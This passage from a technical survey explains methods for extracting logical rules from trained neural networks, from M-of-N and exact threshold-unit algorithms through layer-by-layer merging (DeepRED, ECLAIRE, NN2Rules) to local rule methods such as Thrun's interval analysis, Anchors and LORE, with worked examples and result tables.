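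SUBSET extracted 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for promoters, and 364 rules with 1,072 conditions for splice junctions. The M-of-N algorithm reduced a promoter network of about 3,000 connections to nine rules. One rule requires a "minus-35" region and a "minus-10" region, named for their distance from the start of the gene. The other eight define those regions. The original rules had also required a certain twist in the DNA, but the trained network did not use it.

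Some of the nine rules are still hard to read. One definition of the minus-35 region requires five neighbouring bases to score more than 10 points in total. Each base that matches the pattern TTGAT adds 4 points, and other bases add up to 1.5 or subtract 1.5, depending on their position. The sequence TTGTA scores 12 and passes, while TTGGG scores 9 and fails. TTTCC matches only two bases of the pattern but passes with 12.5. Towell and Shavlik admit that the rules are "somewhat murky", but point out that biologists already use tables of weights much like these.

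### Why ordinary networks are harder

Towell and Shavlik state that randomly configured networks violate the assumptions of their method. A unit that starts with random weights has no label to keep, and its weights are less likely to fall into groups. Even in KBANN networks the groups were loose, and they hoped that new training methods would cluster the weights more tightly so that the algorithm could work on other networks.

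When a unit's inputs come straight from the data, a rule for it such as "2 of A, C and F" can be correct and readable even if the unit itself has no name. The missing name becomes a problem in the next layer, where a rule would have to mention that unit.

If units aren't fully on or off, the rule may be wrong. Suppose A and C are hidden units with activations of 0.8, and all the other inputs to Z are 0. Their contribution is 6.1 × 1.6 = 9.76, which is below 10.9, so Z stays off even though two of its three important inputs seem to be on. At 0.9 each, they contribute 10.98, which is just enough. The learned features of a language model pose the same problem because their strengths vary continuously. To write M-of-N rules about them, we must first choose a cut-off for each feature, and the choice affects whether the rules are right.

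### Other ways to write a unit's rule

Setiono (1997), in *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks by Pruning and Hidden-Unit Splitting*, describes a method that doesn't require hidden units to be named in advance. It prunes the network, then replaces each hidden unit's continuous activation with one of a small number of values. If only a few inputs remain connected to the unit, the method writes rules for each value directly. Otherwise it splits the unit by treating each value as an output of a new, smaller network with its own hidden layer. It trains and prunes that network, and repeats the process until every hidden unit has few inputs.

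Splitting a unit into a small network of new units can greatly reduce the search. A unit with 12 two-valued inputs has 4,096 input combinations, whereas three new units with four inputs each have 16 combinations apiece, or 48 in total. But the new network only approximates the old unit, and its hidden units are no more likely to be meaningful than the original was. Splitting also adds another layer of partial rules to merge. Setiono reports reasonably compact and accurate rule sets for problems in molecular biology and signal processing.

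Another option is to grow a decision tree for each unit. We run many inputs through the network, record whether the unit fires, and train a tree to predict this from the unit's inputs. The method doesn't need groups of similar weights, and it ignores combinations that never occur in the data. This makes the rules shorter, but they may fail on new combinations. A tree that tests one input at a time also has the combinatorial problem. For the 5-of-9 unit, an exact tree stops testing once five inputs are known to be on or five are known to be off. It has 252 leaves, and the unit fires at 126 of them.

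Alexander and Mozer proposed weight templates in 1999. A template is a pattern of weights that corresponds to a logical expression, and the method chooses the one closest to the unit's actual weights. A simple M-of-N template gives each listed input the same weight and every other input a weight of 0. For unit Z, listing A, C and F with a weight of 6.1 leaves a total squared difference of about 4.8. Listing all seven inputs with their average weight of 3.2 leaves about 43, so the three-input template is much closer. But a close match in weights doesn't guarantee the same behaviour. If the threshold were 10.4, the match would be just as close, but the four small weights that the template sets to 0 would affect the unit's output.

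### An exact method for threshold units

Liu and colleagues avoid this kind of approximation. Their algorithm takes a unit with two-valued inputs that fires when its weighted sum reaches a threshold, and returns a logical formula that is exactly equivalent. It starts by making all the weights positive. For the condition 3x1 − 5x2 + 6x3 ≥ 5, it replaces x2 with "not x2", adds 5 to both sides and sorts the terms by weight:

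6x3 + 5(not x2) + 3x1 ≥ 10

The algorithm then looks at the largest weight. If that weight alone reaches the threshold, the formula begins "x3 or …". If the other weights together can't reach it, the formula begins "x3 and …". Here the others add up to only 8, so x3 is necessary, and the remaining condition is 5(not x2) + 3x1 ≥ 4. "Not x2" is enough to meet this condition, but x1 alone isn't. The complete rule is "x3 and not x2", so x1 is irrelevant.

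When neither case applies, the algorithm checks whether the unit has an M-of-N rule that includes all its inputs. For each M, it only needs to test whether the M smallest weights together reach the threshold and the M − 1 largest fall short. If no M passes, it splits the problem into two subproblems, one with the input with the largest weight on and one with it off, and starts again on each.

This procedure gives "(A and (C or F)) or (C and F)" for unit Z. The formula is correct and equivalent to "2 of A, C and F", but the procedure misses this simpler form because its M-of-N check covers only rules that include every input. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness with a similar example, in which one negligible weight turns a 3-of-6 rule into a formula several lines long. Deleting irrelevant inputs first, as Towell and Shavlik do, would solve the problem in both cases. In the worst case,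 the formula still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

They also tried the method on whole networks, combining the formulas layer by layer and allowing at most three conditions in a conjunction. On data for 5,644 mushrooms, three different network designs produced the same rule: a mushroom is edible if its spore print isn't green and it smells of almond, anise or nothing. The rule is 99.7 per cent accurate on the data used to train the networks, but this doesn't measure its fidelity, which is how often it agrees with the networks. When Liu and colleagues trained one of the networks much longer, until its error was very small, the extracted rule grew to more than 20 conditions. The short rule therefore depended partly on when training stopped.

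A rule can also give a probability instead of a definite answer. If a unit fires when 2x1 + 3x2 + x3 − 2x4 is at least 2, and each input is independently on half of the time, the unit fires in 9 of 16 cases. These include 7 of the 8 cases with x2 on and 2 of the 8 with x2 off. These two probabilities roughly show x2's importance, but they don't determine whether the unit fires for any particular input. They also depend on the inputs being independent, which is rarely true of real data.

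Even when every unit has an exact rule, working out what the units do together can be hard. We can tell whether a single threshold unit ever fires by adding up its positive weights and comparing the total with its threshold. Liu and colleagues prove that the same question is NP-hard for an output unit fed by just two hidden units, so no known method answers it quickly in every case. In their proof, both hidden units compute the same weighted sum, with thresholds b and b + 1, and the output fires only if the first is on and the second is off. With whole-number weights, this happens only when some of the weights add up to exactly b, and checking whether any do is a well-known hard problem. The first exclusive-or network has the same design, with weights of 1 and b = 1.

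## Merging rules through the layers

To merge rules about single units, we replace each condition on a hidden unit with the conditions on that unit's inputs that make it true, and repeat this layer by layer until only the network's inputs and outputs remain. It then doesn't matter whether anyone could name the hidden units. The difficulty is that each replacement can turn one rule into many.

### Substitution in the exclusive-or network

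In the first exclusive-or network, the output is 1 if h1 fires and h2 doesn't. Unit h1 fires if x1 = 1 or x2 = 1. Unit h2 fires only if both inputs are 1, so it stays off if x1 = 0 or x2 = 0. Substituting both conditions gives

(x1 = 1 or x2 = 1) and (x1 = 0 or x2 = 0)

To turn this into a flat list of rules, we take one alternative from each bracket in every possible way:

| from "h1 fires" | from "h2 doesn't fire" | result |
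|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1 | x1 = 0 | contradiction |
| x1 = 1 | x2 = 0 | rule |
| x2 = 1 | x1 = 0 | rule |
| x2 = 1 | x2 = 0 | contradiction |

Two of the four conjunctions are contradictory. The other two form the merged description: the output is 1 if x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, or if x1 = 0 and x2 = 1.

Substituting for the condition "h2 doesn't fire" takes more care than substituting for "h1 fires". Suppose a unit fires when A holds and also when B holds, but the extraction found only the rule for A. If a premise needs the unit on, the merged rule will miss the cases where only B holds, which leaves the merged rules incomplete but not wrong. If a premise needs the unit off, the merged rule will treat the unit as off in those cases, and will be wrong for them. We can therefore safely substitute for a negated condition only if we have found every way to make the unit fire.

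In the second exclusive-or network, h1 means "x1 without x2", h2 means "x2 without x1", and the output fires if either does. Substitution gives the same two rules as before, with nothing to discard. The two networks have the same merged rules even though their hidden units are quite different. A complete and exact merge describes only the function from inputs to outputs, so a reader learns no more about the network's inner workings from it than from trying every input. Going through the layers is therefore worthwhile only if it produces better input rules or makes them easier to find.

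### A complete merge with three hidden units

A larger example comes from *NeuroRule*, a 1995 method by Lu, Setiono and Liu. (It is unrelated to the 2026 method of the same name mentioned earlier.) They used artificial records of people with nine attributes, including age, salary, commission, education and make of car. A formula called Function 2 puts a person in Group A in three cases:

- The person is under 40 and earns between 50,000 and 100,000.
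- The person is between 40 and 59 and earns between 75,000 and 125,000.
- The person is 60 or over and earns between 25,000 and 75,000.

Everyone else is in Group B. People who earn 75,000 or more receive no commission, and people who earn less receive at least 10,000, so "commission above 0" means the same as "salary below 75,000".

Lu and colleagues converted each attribute into two-valued inputs with thermometer coding, in which more inputs come on as the value rises. Age, for example, has six inputs. One is always on, and the others come on at 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. After training, they repeatedly deleted connections with little influence and retrained the network, for as long as its accuracy stayed above 90 per cent. They report that 17 of 386 connections remained, although four hidden units, 87 inputs (including a constant one) and two outputs make only 4 × 89 = 356. The pruned network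 had three hidden units and seven inputs:

| input | on when |
|---|---|
| 1 | salary is at least 125,000 |
| 2 | salary is at least 100,000 |
| 4 | salary is at least 50,000 |
| 5 | salary is at least 25,000 |
| 13 | commission is above 0 |
| 15 | age is at least 60 |
| 17 | age is at least 40 |

(Lu and colleagues remark at one point that input 17 marks ages from 20 to 40. This conflicts with their coding, and only "at least 40" leads to their final rules.)

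The hidden units use tanh, so their activations can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. To reduce these to a manageable number of values, the method goes through the training examples and puts each activation in the nearest existing cluster if it is within a set distance. Otherwise, the activation starts a new cluster. The method then replaces each activation with the average of its cluster. If this makes the network too inaccurate, the method starts again with a smaller distance.

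The order of the examples can affect the result. With a distance of 0.6, the activations −0.9, −0.4 and 0.1 form two clusters if −0.9 comes first, because 0.1 is too far from −0.9 to join its cluster. If −0.4 comes first, both others are close enough to join it, so there is only one cluster.

For Function 2, a distance of 0.6 preserved the network's accuracy and left units 1, 2 and 3 with three, two and three values. That makes 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 combinations, few enough to compute the output for each one. The table gives the activation of the output unit for Group A.

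| unit 2 | unit 3 | unit 1 at −1 | unit 1 at 0 | unit 1 at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The network answers "Group A" for five of the 18 combinations, and three rules cover them:

- Unit 2 is at 0 and unit 3 is at −1.
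- Unit 1 is at −1, unit 2 is at 1 and unit 3 is at −1.
- Unit 1 is at −1, unit 2 is at 0 and unit 3 is at 0.24.

The next step is to find the inputs that produce each of these values. Unit 2 is at 1 if salary is at least 100,000 or age is at least 40, so it is at 1 for both a 25-year-old who earns 120,000 and a 70-year-old who earns 20,000. There is no ordinary name for that group. Unit 1 is at −1 if commission is above 0. It is also at −1 if commission is 0, salary is below 125,000 and age is between 40 and 59. Unit 3 is at −1 if commission is 0, or if salary is at least 25,000 and age is at least 60.

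Each of the three values in the second output rule can arise in two ways, so substitution produces 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conjunctions. Four contradict themselves, because they need commission to be both zero and above zero, or age to be both under 60 and at least 60. A fifth needs a commission above 0 with a salary of at least 100,000, which never occurs in these records. A sixth only adds a condition to one of the remaining two. The first output rule produces two conjunctions, one of which describes a person who is under 40 and at least 60. The third produces four, of which one survives. Altogether, 14 conjunctions reduce to four rules for Group A:

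| age | salary | commission | salary range this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 40 | below 100,000 | 0 | 75,000 to 100,000 |
| under 40 | at least 50,000 | above 0 | 50,000 to 75,000 |
| 40 to 59 | below 125,000 | 0 | 75,000 to 125,000 |
| 60 or over | at least 25,000 | above 0 | 25,000 to 75,000 |

These rules are easy to read, even though they combine three hidden units with no obvious meaning of their own. With Group B as the default, they match Function 2 except when a salary is exactly on a boundary.

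The merged rules also show that the network relies on commission, although Function 2 depends only on age and salary. Pruning removed the salary input for the 75,000 threshold, and the network uses commission to tell whether salary is above or below it. If employers began to pay commission to everyone, the network would start to misclassify people. Replacing commission with salary in the rules would make them tidier but would hide this weakness.

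Some of the success came from the way Lu and colleagues prepared the data. They divided salary into intervals at multiples of 25,000 and age at multiples of ten, and every boundary in Function 2 falls on one of these cut points. The tree learner C4.5 had to find its own boundaries. It put one at 98,469 instead of 100,000, for example, and produced eight rules for Group A.

The merged rules were less exact when the pruned network was less accurate. For Function 4, in which the salary range also depends on education, the network classified 92.9 per cent of test records correctly, and only two of the five merged rules were exact parts of the true function. In a test on 10,000 new records, the least accurate rule was right for 78.3 per cent of the records it covered.

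### How depth multiplies the rules

In a network with several hidden layers, the conditions that replace a hidden unit may also refer to hidden units, so they must be replaced too. If a premise has k conditions and each can arise in r ways, substitution produces r^k conjunctions. It also makes the premises longer, which raises k for the next layer.

Suppose we start with one rule that has two conditions. Each condition on a hidden unit can arise in three ways, each of which is a conjunction of two conditions on the layer below. If nothing cancels, a network with three hidden layers needs three rounds of substitution:

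| rounds | rules | conditions in each rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 9 | 4 |
| 2 | 729 | 8 |
| 3 | 4,782,969 | 16 |

Many of these conjunctions can usually be dropped because they are contradictory or duplicates, as were ten of the 14 for Function 2. But a method can't rely on this, and some functions have no short flat rule set.

The first method designed for deep networks was DeepRED. Zilke's *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks* bases it on an earlier method for a single hidden layer. DeepRED first grows a decision tree that predicts the network's answer from the last hidden layer. The tree tests conditions such as "h2 exceeds 0.5". For each condition, DeepRED grows another tree that predicts from the layer below whether the condition holds, and it continues down to the inputs. It then merges the rules from all the trees. DeepRED doesn't search through combinations of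 weights, and the trees choose the cut-offs. But merging still multiplies the number of rules, and Zilke reports that some experiments could not finish because they needed too much memory or time.

A later version, REM-D, uses a newer tree learner, C5.0, and substitutes each set of rules as soon as it is available. This saves memory, but the rules still multiply as they are merged. Both methods take exponential time in the worst case, according to *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021).

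Multiplication also makes the size of the result unpredictable, because a decision tree can change a great deal when its training data change slightly. Suppose a premise has three conditions, and the tree for each yields five rules in one run and ten in another. The merged rule sets then have 125 and 1,000 rules, so a twofold difference becomes an eightfold one. An earlier paper on REM-D attributed such variation to differences in how readable the networks' hidden layers were. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that the merging itself is responsible, and their experiments support this, because a method that doesn't multiply produced much steadier rule sets from the same networks.

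### Replacing whole premises

That method is ECLAIRE, short for Efficient Clause-wise Rule Extraction. It replaces an entire premise at once instead of replacing each condition separately. For every hidden layer, it does the following:

1. Run the training examples through the network and record the layer's activations and the network's answers.
2. Use C5.0 to learn rules that predict the answers from the activations.
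3. For each of these rules, mark every training example for which the premise holds.
4. Use C5.0 again to learn rules that predict these marks from the inputs.
5. Keep the rules that predict that the premise holds, and give them the original rule's answer as their conclusion.

ECLAIRE puts the rules from all the layers into one set and classifies each input by a vote among the rules it matches, with a default answer if it matches none. If two conditions in the same premise can arise in 10 and 20 ways, DeepRED combines them into 200 conjunctions. If two whole premises need 10 and 20 input rules, ECLAIRE ends up with 30 rules. ECLAIRE maps each layer directly to the inputs, so an extra layer adds rules but does not multiply them. With C5.0 as the rule learner, the running time grows at most in proportion to the number of layers, the width of the widest layer and the cube of the number of training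 examples.

The input rules are learned from examples, so they only approximate the hidden premises and may not cover every way in which a premise can hold. But DeepRED also learns its rules from examples, and its errors accumulate through the layers. If each of three steps is right 95 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, all three are right only about 86 per cent of the time.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested the methods on a version of exclusive-or with ten inputs, each a random number between 0 and 1. The answer is 1 if exactly one of the first two inputs rounds to 1, and the other eight inputs have no effect. They trained networks with three hidden layers on this task and split the 1,000 examples into five parts for testing.

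| method | rules | fidelity | running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRED (with C5.0) | 9,150 | 88.1% | 391 seconds |
| REM-D | 3,337 | 88.2% | 116 seconds |
| ECLAIRE | 87 | 91.4% | 4 seconds |

The first two rule counts have standard deviations of about 16,000 and 6,300, well above their means, so one or two of the five runs probably account for most of the rules. ECLAIRE's standard deviation was 16. Its rules rarely used the eight irrelevant inputs, whereas many of the rules from the other two methods did. The fidelity figures for all three methods are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers tried several settings and reported the one that did best on the test data.

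### Comparison with a black-box learner

A simpler method is to ignore the hidden layers and train C5.0 on the network's answers. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested this as well:

| task | black-box rules | black-box fidelity | ECLAIRE rules | ECLAIRE fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exclusive-or with ten inputs | 1 | 53.0% | 87 | 91.4% |
| breast cancer, receptor type | 22 | 93.0% | 48 | 94.7% |
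| breast cancer, tissue type | 13 | 89.3% | 30 | 89.4% |
| MAGIC (gamma rays) | 58 | 85.4% | 396 | 87.4% |
| MiniBooNE (neutrinos) | 151 | 94.1% | 1,485 | 94.6% |
| letters, with C5.0 | 468 | 60.3% | 1,219 | 55.7% |
| letters, with another tree learner | 1,094 | 85.2% | 3,706 | 85.3% |

On exclusive-or, the black-box learner returned only a default answer. A tree learner chooses one test at a time, and splitting the cases on either important input alone leaves the two answers about equally common on both sides of the split. Hidden layers can break this problem into easier parts. In the second hand-made exclusive-or network, the premise "h1 fires" holds only when x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. A tree learner can find this from the inputs, because the premise holds in a quarter of all cases but in half of those with x1 = 1. In the first network, the premise "h1 fires and h2 doesn't" is exclusive-or itself,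 so replacing it with rules about the inputs is as hard as the original task. ECLAIRE therefore gains from the hidden layers only when some hidden premises are easier to learn than the network's answer.

Even this success depends on the tree learner. Trieu and Son (2026) report in *xDNN(ASP)* that a different learner reached 84.4 per cent accuracy on data of the same kind, where C5.0 reached 52.6 per cent. The gap may have arisen because Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had switched on a C5.0 option that discards seemingly irrelevant inputs before growing the tree.

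On the other tasks, going through the layers helped little. For MiniBooNE, a physics data set with about 130,000 examples, it multiplied the number of rules by ten and the running time by 34, but raised fidelity by only half a percentage point. On the letters task with C5.0, it lowered fidelity. The breast tissue task is a poor test of either method because one class makes up 91.3 per cent of the cases, so always predicting that class would be more accurate than using any of the rule sets.

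The small gains may also come from voting rather than from the hidden layers. ECLAIRE combines several rule sets by voting, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compare this to a random forest, in which many trees vote and their individual errors partly cancel. On the letters task, adding a rule set learned directly from the inputs raised fidelity from 85.3 to 88.8 per cent. On MiniBooNE, using only every third hidden layer halved the number of rules and hardly affected fidelity. Researchers would need to compare ECLAIRE with several black-box rule sets that also vote to separate the effect of the layers from that of voting, but this comparison is missing.

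A black-box learner is therefore a sensible first choice for someone who only wants rules about inputs, and ECLAIRE is worth trying if the black-box learner's fidelity is poor.

### Merging exactly

A stronger reason to use the weights is exactness, which a learner that relies on examples can't guarantee. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) extracts exact rules from networks of ReLUs, provided the inputs are categories, such as colours or age groups. It gives each hidden unit a list of cases, with a formula for the activation in each case. Many earlier methods treated each hidden unit as on or off, which doesn't work for a ReLU.

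Their example is a network that decides whether a tomato is ripe. It has two hidden units, n1 and n2, and answers "ripe" if n1 + n2 − 1 is at least 0. The inputs are colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big), each with one two-valued input per category. The hidden units are

n1 = ReLU(4·red + yellow + small + 2·medium + 2·big − 5)
n2 = ReLU(3·red + 2·yellow + 2·small + 3·medium + 3·big − 5)

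A tomato has exactly one colour and one size, so for a red tomato both formulas reduce to medium + big. The output sum is then 2(medium + big) − 1, which is 1 for a medium or big tomato and −1 for a small one. For a yellow tomato, both units are 0 and the sum is −1. The merged rules for a ripe tomato are "red and medium" and "red and big", and every other tomato is unripe.

The method works the same way in deeper networks. If, in a given case, each activation in one layer is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, then so is the sum that enters the next unit. NN2Rules can therefore write that unit's rules in terms of the inputs, with no hidden units in the premises.

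The cases still have to be combined, and p units with n cases each have up to n^p combinations. Lal and Mithal avoid checking them all by making every rule test the features in a fixed order, such as colour first and size second. Two rules are then compatible only if one is the beginning of the other, as with "red" and "red and small". Once the lists are sorted, the method can find the compatible pairs quickly. The drawback is fragmentation, because a rule that depends only on size has to become one rule for red tomatoes and another for yellow ones.

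Lal and Mithal trained networks with hidden layers of six and three units on four public data sets. For comparison, they counted the rules needed to memorise every distinct positive case in the training data.

| data set | possible inputs | memorised cases | exact rules | exact rules that apply to training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 108,864 | 1,793 | 12,802 | 553 |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 344 | 2,064 | 134 |
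| Nursery | 12,960 | 6,663 | 280 | 242 |
| Cars | 1,728 | 414 | 182 | 163 |

An exact description of the Adult Income network, which has only nine hidden units, needs seven times as many rules as memorising the positive training cases. The description can be longer because it covers every possible input, including combinations nobody has observed. More than 12,000 of its rules apply to no training example. The other 553 agree with the network on 99.2 per cent of test cases.

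Whether the rules that apply to no training example matter depends on how the rules will be used. Someone looking for the network's mistakes may need them. On the Nursery and Cars data, the rules that do apply to training examples agree with the network on 98.5 and 94.5 per cent of test cases, but on only about 53 and 54 per cent of the cases the network got wrong. These percentages fit 17 of 32 errors and 7 of 13, so the samples are small. The full set of rules reproduces every error because it agrees with the network on every input.

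### Avoiding the full merge

Some recent methods reduce the growth in rules by merging less. *Bern2Edge*, the 2026 method for small devices mentioned earlier, writes its premises only about units in the first hidden layer. The weighted sum entering such a unit is computed directly from the inputs, so there is nothing to substitute. For example, a rule might require 0.6a − 0.3b to lie between 0.2 and 0.5, where a and b are inputs. The rule's conclusion is the answer the network gives most often when the premise holds, so the later layers influence the rules only through the network's answers.

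On the MAGIC data, this produced 44 rules with an accuracy of 84.4 per cent, compared with 396 rules and 84.6 per cent for ECLAIRE. The rule counts aren't directly comparable. ECLAIRE's conditions each compare one input with a cut-off, whereas these can combine up to three inputs with different weights. A separate decision tree handles inputs that match no rule. The method also requires training a new network with special activation functions. Its fidelity of 91.8 per cent refers to that network, whereas ECLAIRE's 87.4 refers to an ordinary one. (*Bern2Edge* gives 89.4 per cent for ECLAIRE, but that is ECLAIRE's result for the breast tissue data.)

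Trieu and Son keep the hidden units in the description. Their method, xDNN(ASP), grows trees from the last hidden layer down to the inputs, much as DeepRED does, but leaves the resulting rules unmerged. Together, the rules form a logic program that a computer can run. For a small exclusive-or network with two hidden layers, the program has six rules. Call the relevant unit in the first layer a and the one in the second layer b:

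- If b is at most −0.372, the answer is 0.
- If the program can't show that b is at most −0.372, the answer is 1.
- If a is at most 0.223, then b is at most −0.372.
- If a exceeds 0.746, then b is at most −0.372.
- If both inputs are 0, then a is at most 0.223.
- If both inputs are 1, then a exceeds 0.746.

This avoids the multiplication because each condition keeps its own short list of rules. In the earlier example with three rounds of substitution, the unmerged description would have 1 + 6 + 36 + 216 = 259 rules instead of nearly 4.8 million. It would have even fewer if several premises shared conditions. Trieu and Son state that the program grows in proportion to the size of the network.

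The "not" in the program's second rule means that the program concludes a condition is false whenever its rules fail to show that it is true. This makes the program shorter, since it needs rules only for when each condition is true, but the program also treats a condition as false in any case those rules miss. For example, if the last rule were missing, the program would output 1 when both inputs are 1.

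The six rules are readable mainly because we can work out what the hidden conditions mean. For example, "unit a exceeds 0.746" means that both inputs are on, and knowing this makes the program easy to follow. If a condition has no such simple meaning, a reader has to trace it back to the inputs and consider all the ways it could arise, which amounts to doing the merge by hand. Unmerged rules are therefore easier to read than merged ones only when the hidden conditions mean something, so the tests of single units matter again. Trieu and Son acknowledge that inspecting a program by eye may be difficult.

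On exclusive-or with ten inputs, their best program was 94 per cent accurate and the network behind it 96.3 per cent. They measure fidelity by comparing these two accuracies, but this doesn't show how often the program and the network agree. Agreement could be anywhere from 90.3 per cent, if the two erred on entirely different inputs, to 97.7 per cent, if the program also got wrong every input that the network did. The networks in this test had a single hidden layer, so the test provides no evidence about how well the method works on deeper networks.

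Trieu and Son also use the programs, without having to read them, to rank hidden units. They score each unit by multiplying the number of times it appears in a conclusion by the number of times it appears in a premise. On a harder task, where the answer depends on three inputs instead of two, a small group of units accounted for most of the total score. They then trained a network with 10 hidden units instead of 128. Its accuracy was 92.1 per cent, compared with 91.9 for the larger network, and the accuracy of the extracted program fell only from 83.4 to 82.8 per cent.

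## Combining rules found around single inputs

So far, each fragment has covered a unit or a layer. A fragment can also cover the network's behavior near a single input. Such a local rule contains only the inputs and the network's output, so it needs no substitution. But it describes only a small part of what the network does, so describing the whole network takes many local rules that fit together.

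### Proving a rule and widening it

Thrun (1995), in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, proposed an early method of this kind for networks whose hidden units "do not represent clear, logical entities". His method, validity-interval analysis, gives every unit an interval in which its activation must lie, then narrows the intervals until they stop changing or contradict one another.

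The method narrows the intervals in two passes. The forward pass computes the smallest and largest weighted sum a unit can receive, given the intervals of the units that feed it. Because the nonlinear function always increases, these two sums give the new limits of the unit's activation. The backward pass finds which activations in the earlier layer are still possible, given the intervals in the later one. Both passes use linear programming, a standard technique for finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum while other weighted sums stay within set limits.

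To prove the rule "if the inputs lie in this box, the answer is yes", the method assumes that the inputs lie in the box and the answer is no. If this leads to a contradiction, the rule holds for every input in the box.

Suppose the inputs of the first exclusive-or network can take any value from 0 to 1. Hidden unit h1 fires when x1 + x2 is above 0.5, h2 fires when it is above 1.5, and the output is 1 when only h1 fires. One possible rule is "if x1 is at least 0.6 and x2 is at most 0.4, then the output is 1". For every input in the box this rule covers, the sum lies between 0.6 and 1.4, so h1 fires and h2 doesn't. The output is therefore always 1, which proves the rule for infinitely many inputs without testing any of them.

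Thrun finds such rules by starting from one example. A rule that covers only that example is trivially true. The method then enlarges the box of inputs the rule covers in small steps, as long as the proof succeeds. Starting from (0.8, 0.2), the box in our example can grow until it covers every input with x1 above 0.5 and x2 at most 0.5. Lowering the limit on x1 to 0.4 would include (0.4, 0), and raising the limit on x2 to 0.6 would include (1, 0.6), but the network outputs 0 for both.

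The method proves only true rules, but it can miss some. It analyses each layer of weights separately, so its intervals may allow combinations of activations that no input can produce. Thrun also warns that running so many linear programs can be slow.

### Ten thousand rules for a robot arm

Thrun tested the method on a network that predicts the position of a robot arm's tip from the angles of its five joints. Some combinations of angles would drive the arm into the table it stands on, and he wanted rules that separate safe combinations from unsafe ones. He started a new rule from each random combination that matched no existing rule.

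| rules | average share of the space covered by each | share covered by all together |
|---|---|---|
| first 10 | 9.79% | 30.2% |
| first 100 | 2.59% | 47.8% |
| first 1,000 | 1.20% | 61.6% |
| first 10,000 | 0.335% | 84.4% |

(Thrun's text also states that about 11 rules cover more than half of the space, which doesn't fit these figures.)

The first ten rules cover only 30.2 per cent of the space, though they would cover almost 98 per cent if they didn't overlap. The overlap wastes rules but does no other harm. Since each rule has a proof, two rules with different answers can never apply to the same input.

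Later rules add less because they lie closer to the boundary between safe and unsafe positions, where only small boxes fit. The same happens in the exclusive-or example, where the network outputs 1 in a diagonal band across the square of possible inputs. Two boxes cover two thirds of that band, four cover five sixths, and eight cover eleven twelfths. Each doubling of the number of boxes halves the uncovered part, so no finite number covers the whole band. The band's boundary consists of straight lines, whereas Thrun describes the robot arm's boundary as highly nonlinear.

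He concluded that it may never be possible to turn arbitrary networks into compact and accurate rule sets, and wrote that "neural networks are their own best description". The robot arm example supports this conclusion if the aim is a complete description made of boxes. But a partial description can still be useful. One of his rules guarantees safety whenever the second joint is at no more than 90.5 degrees and the third at no more than 27.3 degrees. It places no condition on the other three joints and covers 17.1 per cent of the space. An operator who needs only a large safe region could use that rule alone.

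### Anchors and LORE

Later methods used sampling instead of proof. Like Trepan, they only query the classifier, and their rules hold only for most of the inputs they cover.

Anchors, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2018, builds a premise one condition at a time. Suppose a lender's network refuses a loan to a 22-year-old without a job. Anchors starts with an empty premise, which covers everybody. It then tries conditions that the applicant satisfies, such as "under 25" or "no job", and queries the network about randomly generated applicants who satisfy each one. It keeps the condition that makes a refusal most likely and repeats the search until the rule reaches a set precision, such as 95 per cent. Among rules that are precise enough, it favours those that cover more cases. Numerical inputs must be divided into ranges beforehand.

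LORE (Local Rule-based Explanations) learns a small decision tree around the input. In *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) generate the tree's training examples with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters candidate inputs and keeps the best. They start with identical copies of the input and run the algorithm for ten generations. One run searches for similar inputs that get the same answer, and another for similar inputs that get a different one. In the first run, a candidate scores 1 minus its distance from the original, plus 1 if the classifier gives it the same answer. A candidate at distance 0.1 scores 1.9 if the answer is the same and 0.9 if it isn't. An exact copy loses a point, so it scores only 1. Together, the two runs produce about 1,000 neighbours, many of them near the boundary between the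 two answers.

The path that the original input follows through the tree becomes the rule. In one example, a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 is refused a loan under the rule "if age is at most 25, the job is clerk and income is at most 900, then refuse". LORE also finds paths that lead to the opposite answer and keeps those the applicant comes closest to satisfying, which are called counterfactual rules. This tree has two, and each requires one change, either an income above 900 or a job other than clerk.

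The two methods can produce quite different rules for the same input. For one applicant in a German credit data set, the Anchors rule requires a "critical account" in the credit history and a loan of at most 18 months. LORE's rule also requires the critical account, but it has no condition on the length of the loan. It requires an amount above 836, a home that the applicant owns and no other debtors. (A later paper by the same group prints LORE's rule with "at most 836".)

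The same method can give different rules for the same input on different runs, because it samples at random. Guidotti and colleagues ran each method ten times per input and compared the features that the resulting rules mentioned. Their score divides the number of features that two rules share by the number that appear in either, so two rules with three features each score 0.5 if they share two. For neural networks, the average scores on three data sets were 0.69, 0.83 and 0.81 for LORE, and 0.53, 0.79 and 0.65 for Anchors. Some of the disagreement among local rules therefore comes from the sampling rather than the network.

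### What goes wrong when local rules meet

A local rule may omit a condition that matters elsewhere because the input it concerns hardly varies among the neighbours. In the exclusive-or network, for example, the answer near (0.5, 0.1) changes from 0 to 1 as x1 rises past 0.4, so a natural local rule is "if x1 exceeds 0.4, the output is 1". Near (0.5, 0.9), the answer changes from 1 to 0 as x1 rises past 0.6, which suggests "if x1 exceeds 0.6, the output is 0". Each rule describes its own surroundings well, but in one rule set they contradict each other for every input with x1 above 0.6. The network is consistent, and the contradiction disappears once each rule includes a condition on x2.

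*Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* (2020) makes a related objection to merging local rules. Explaining each input separately may give inconsistent explanations for nearby inputs, which makes the model harder to understand and trust.

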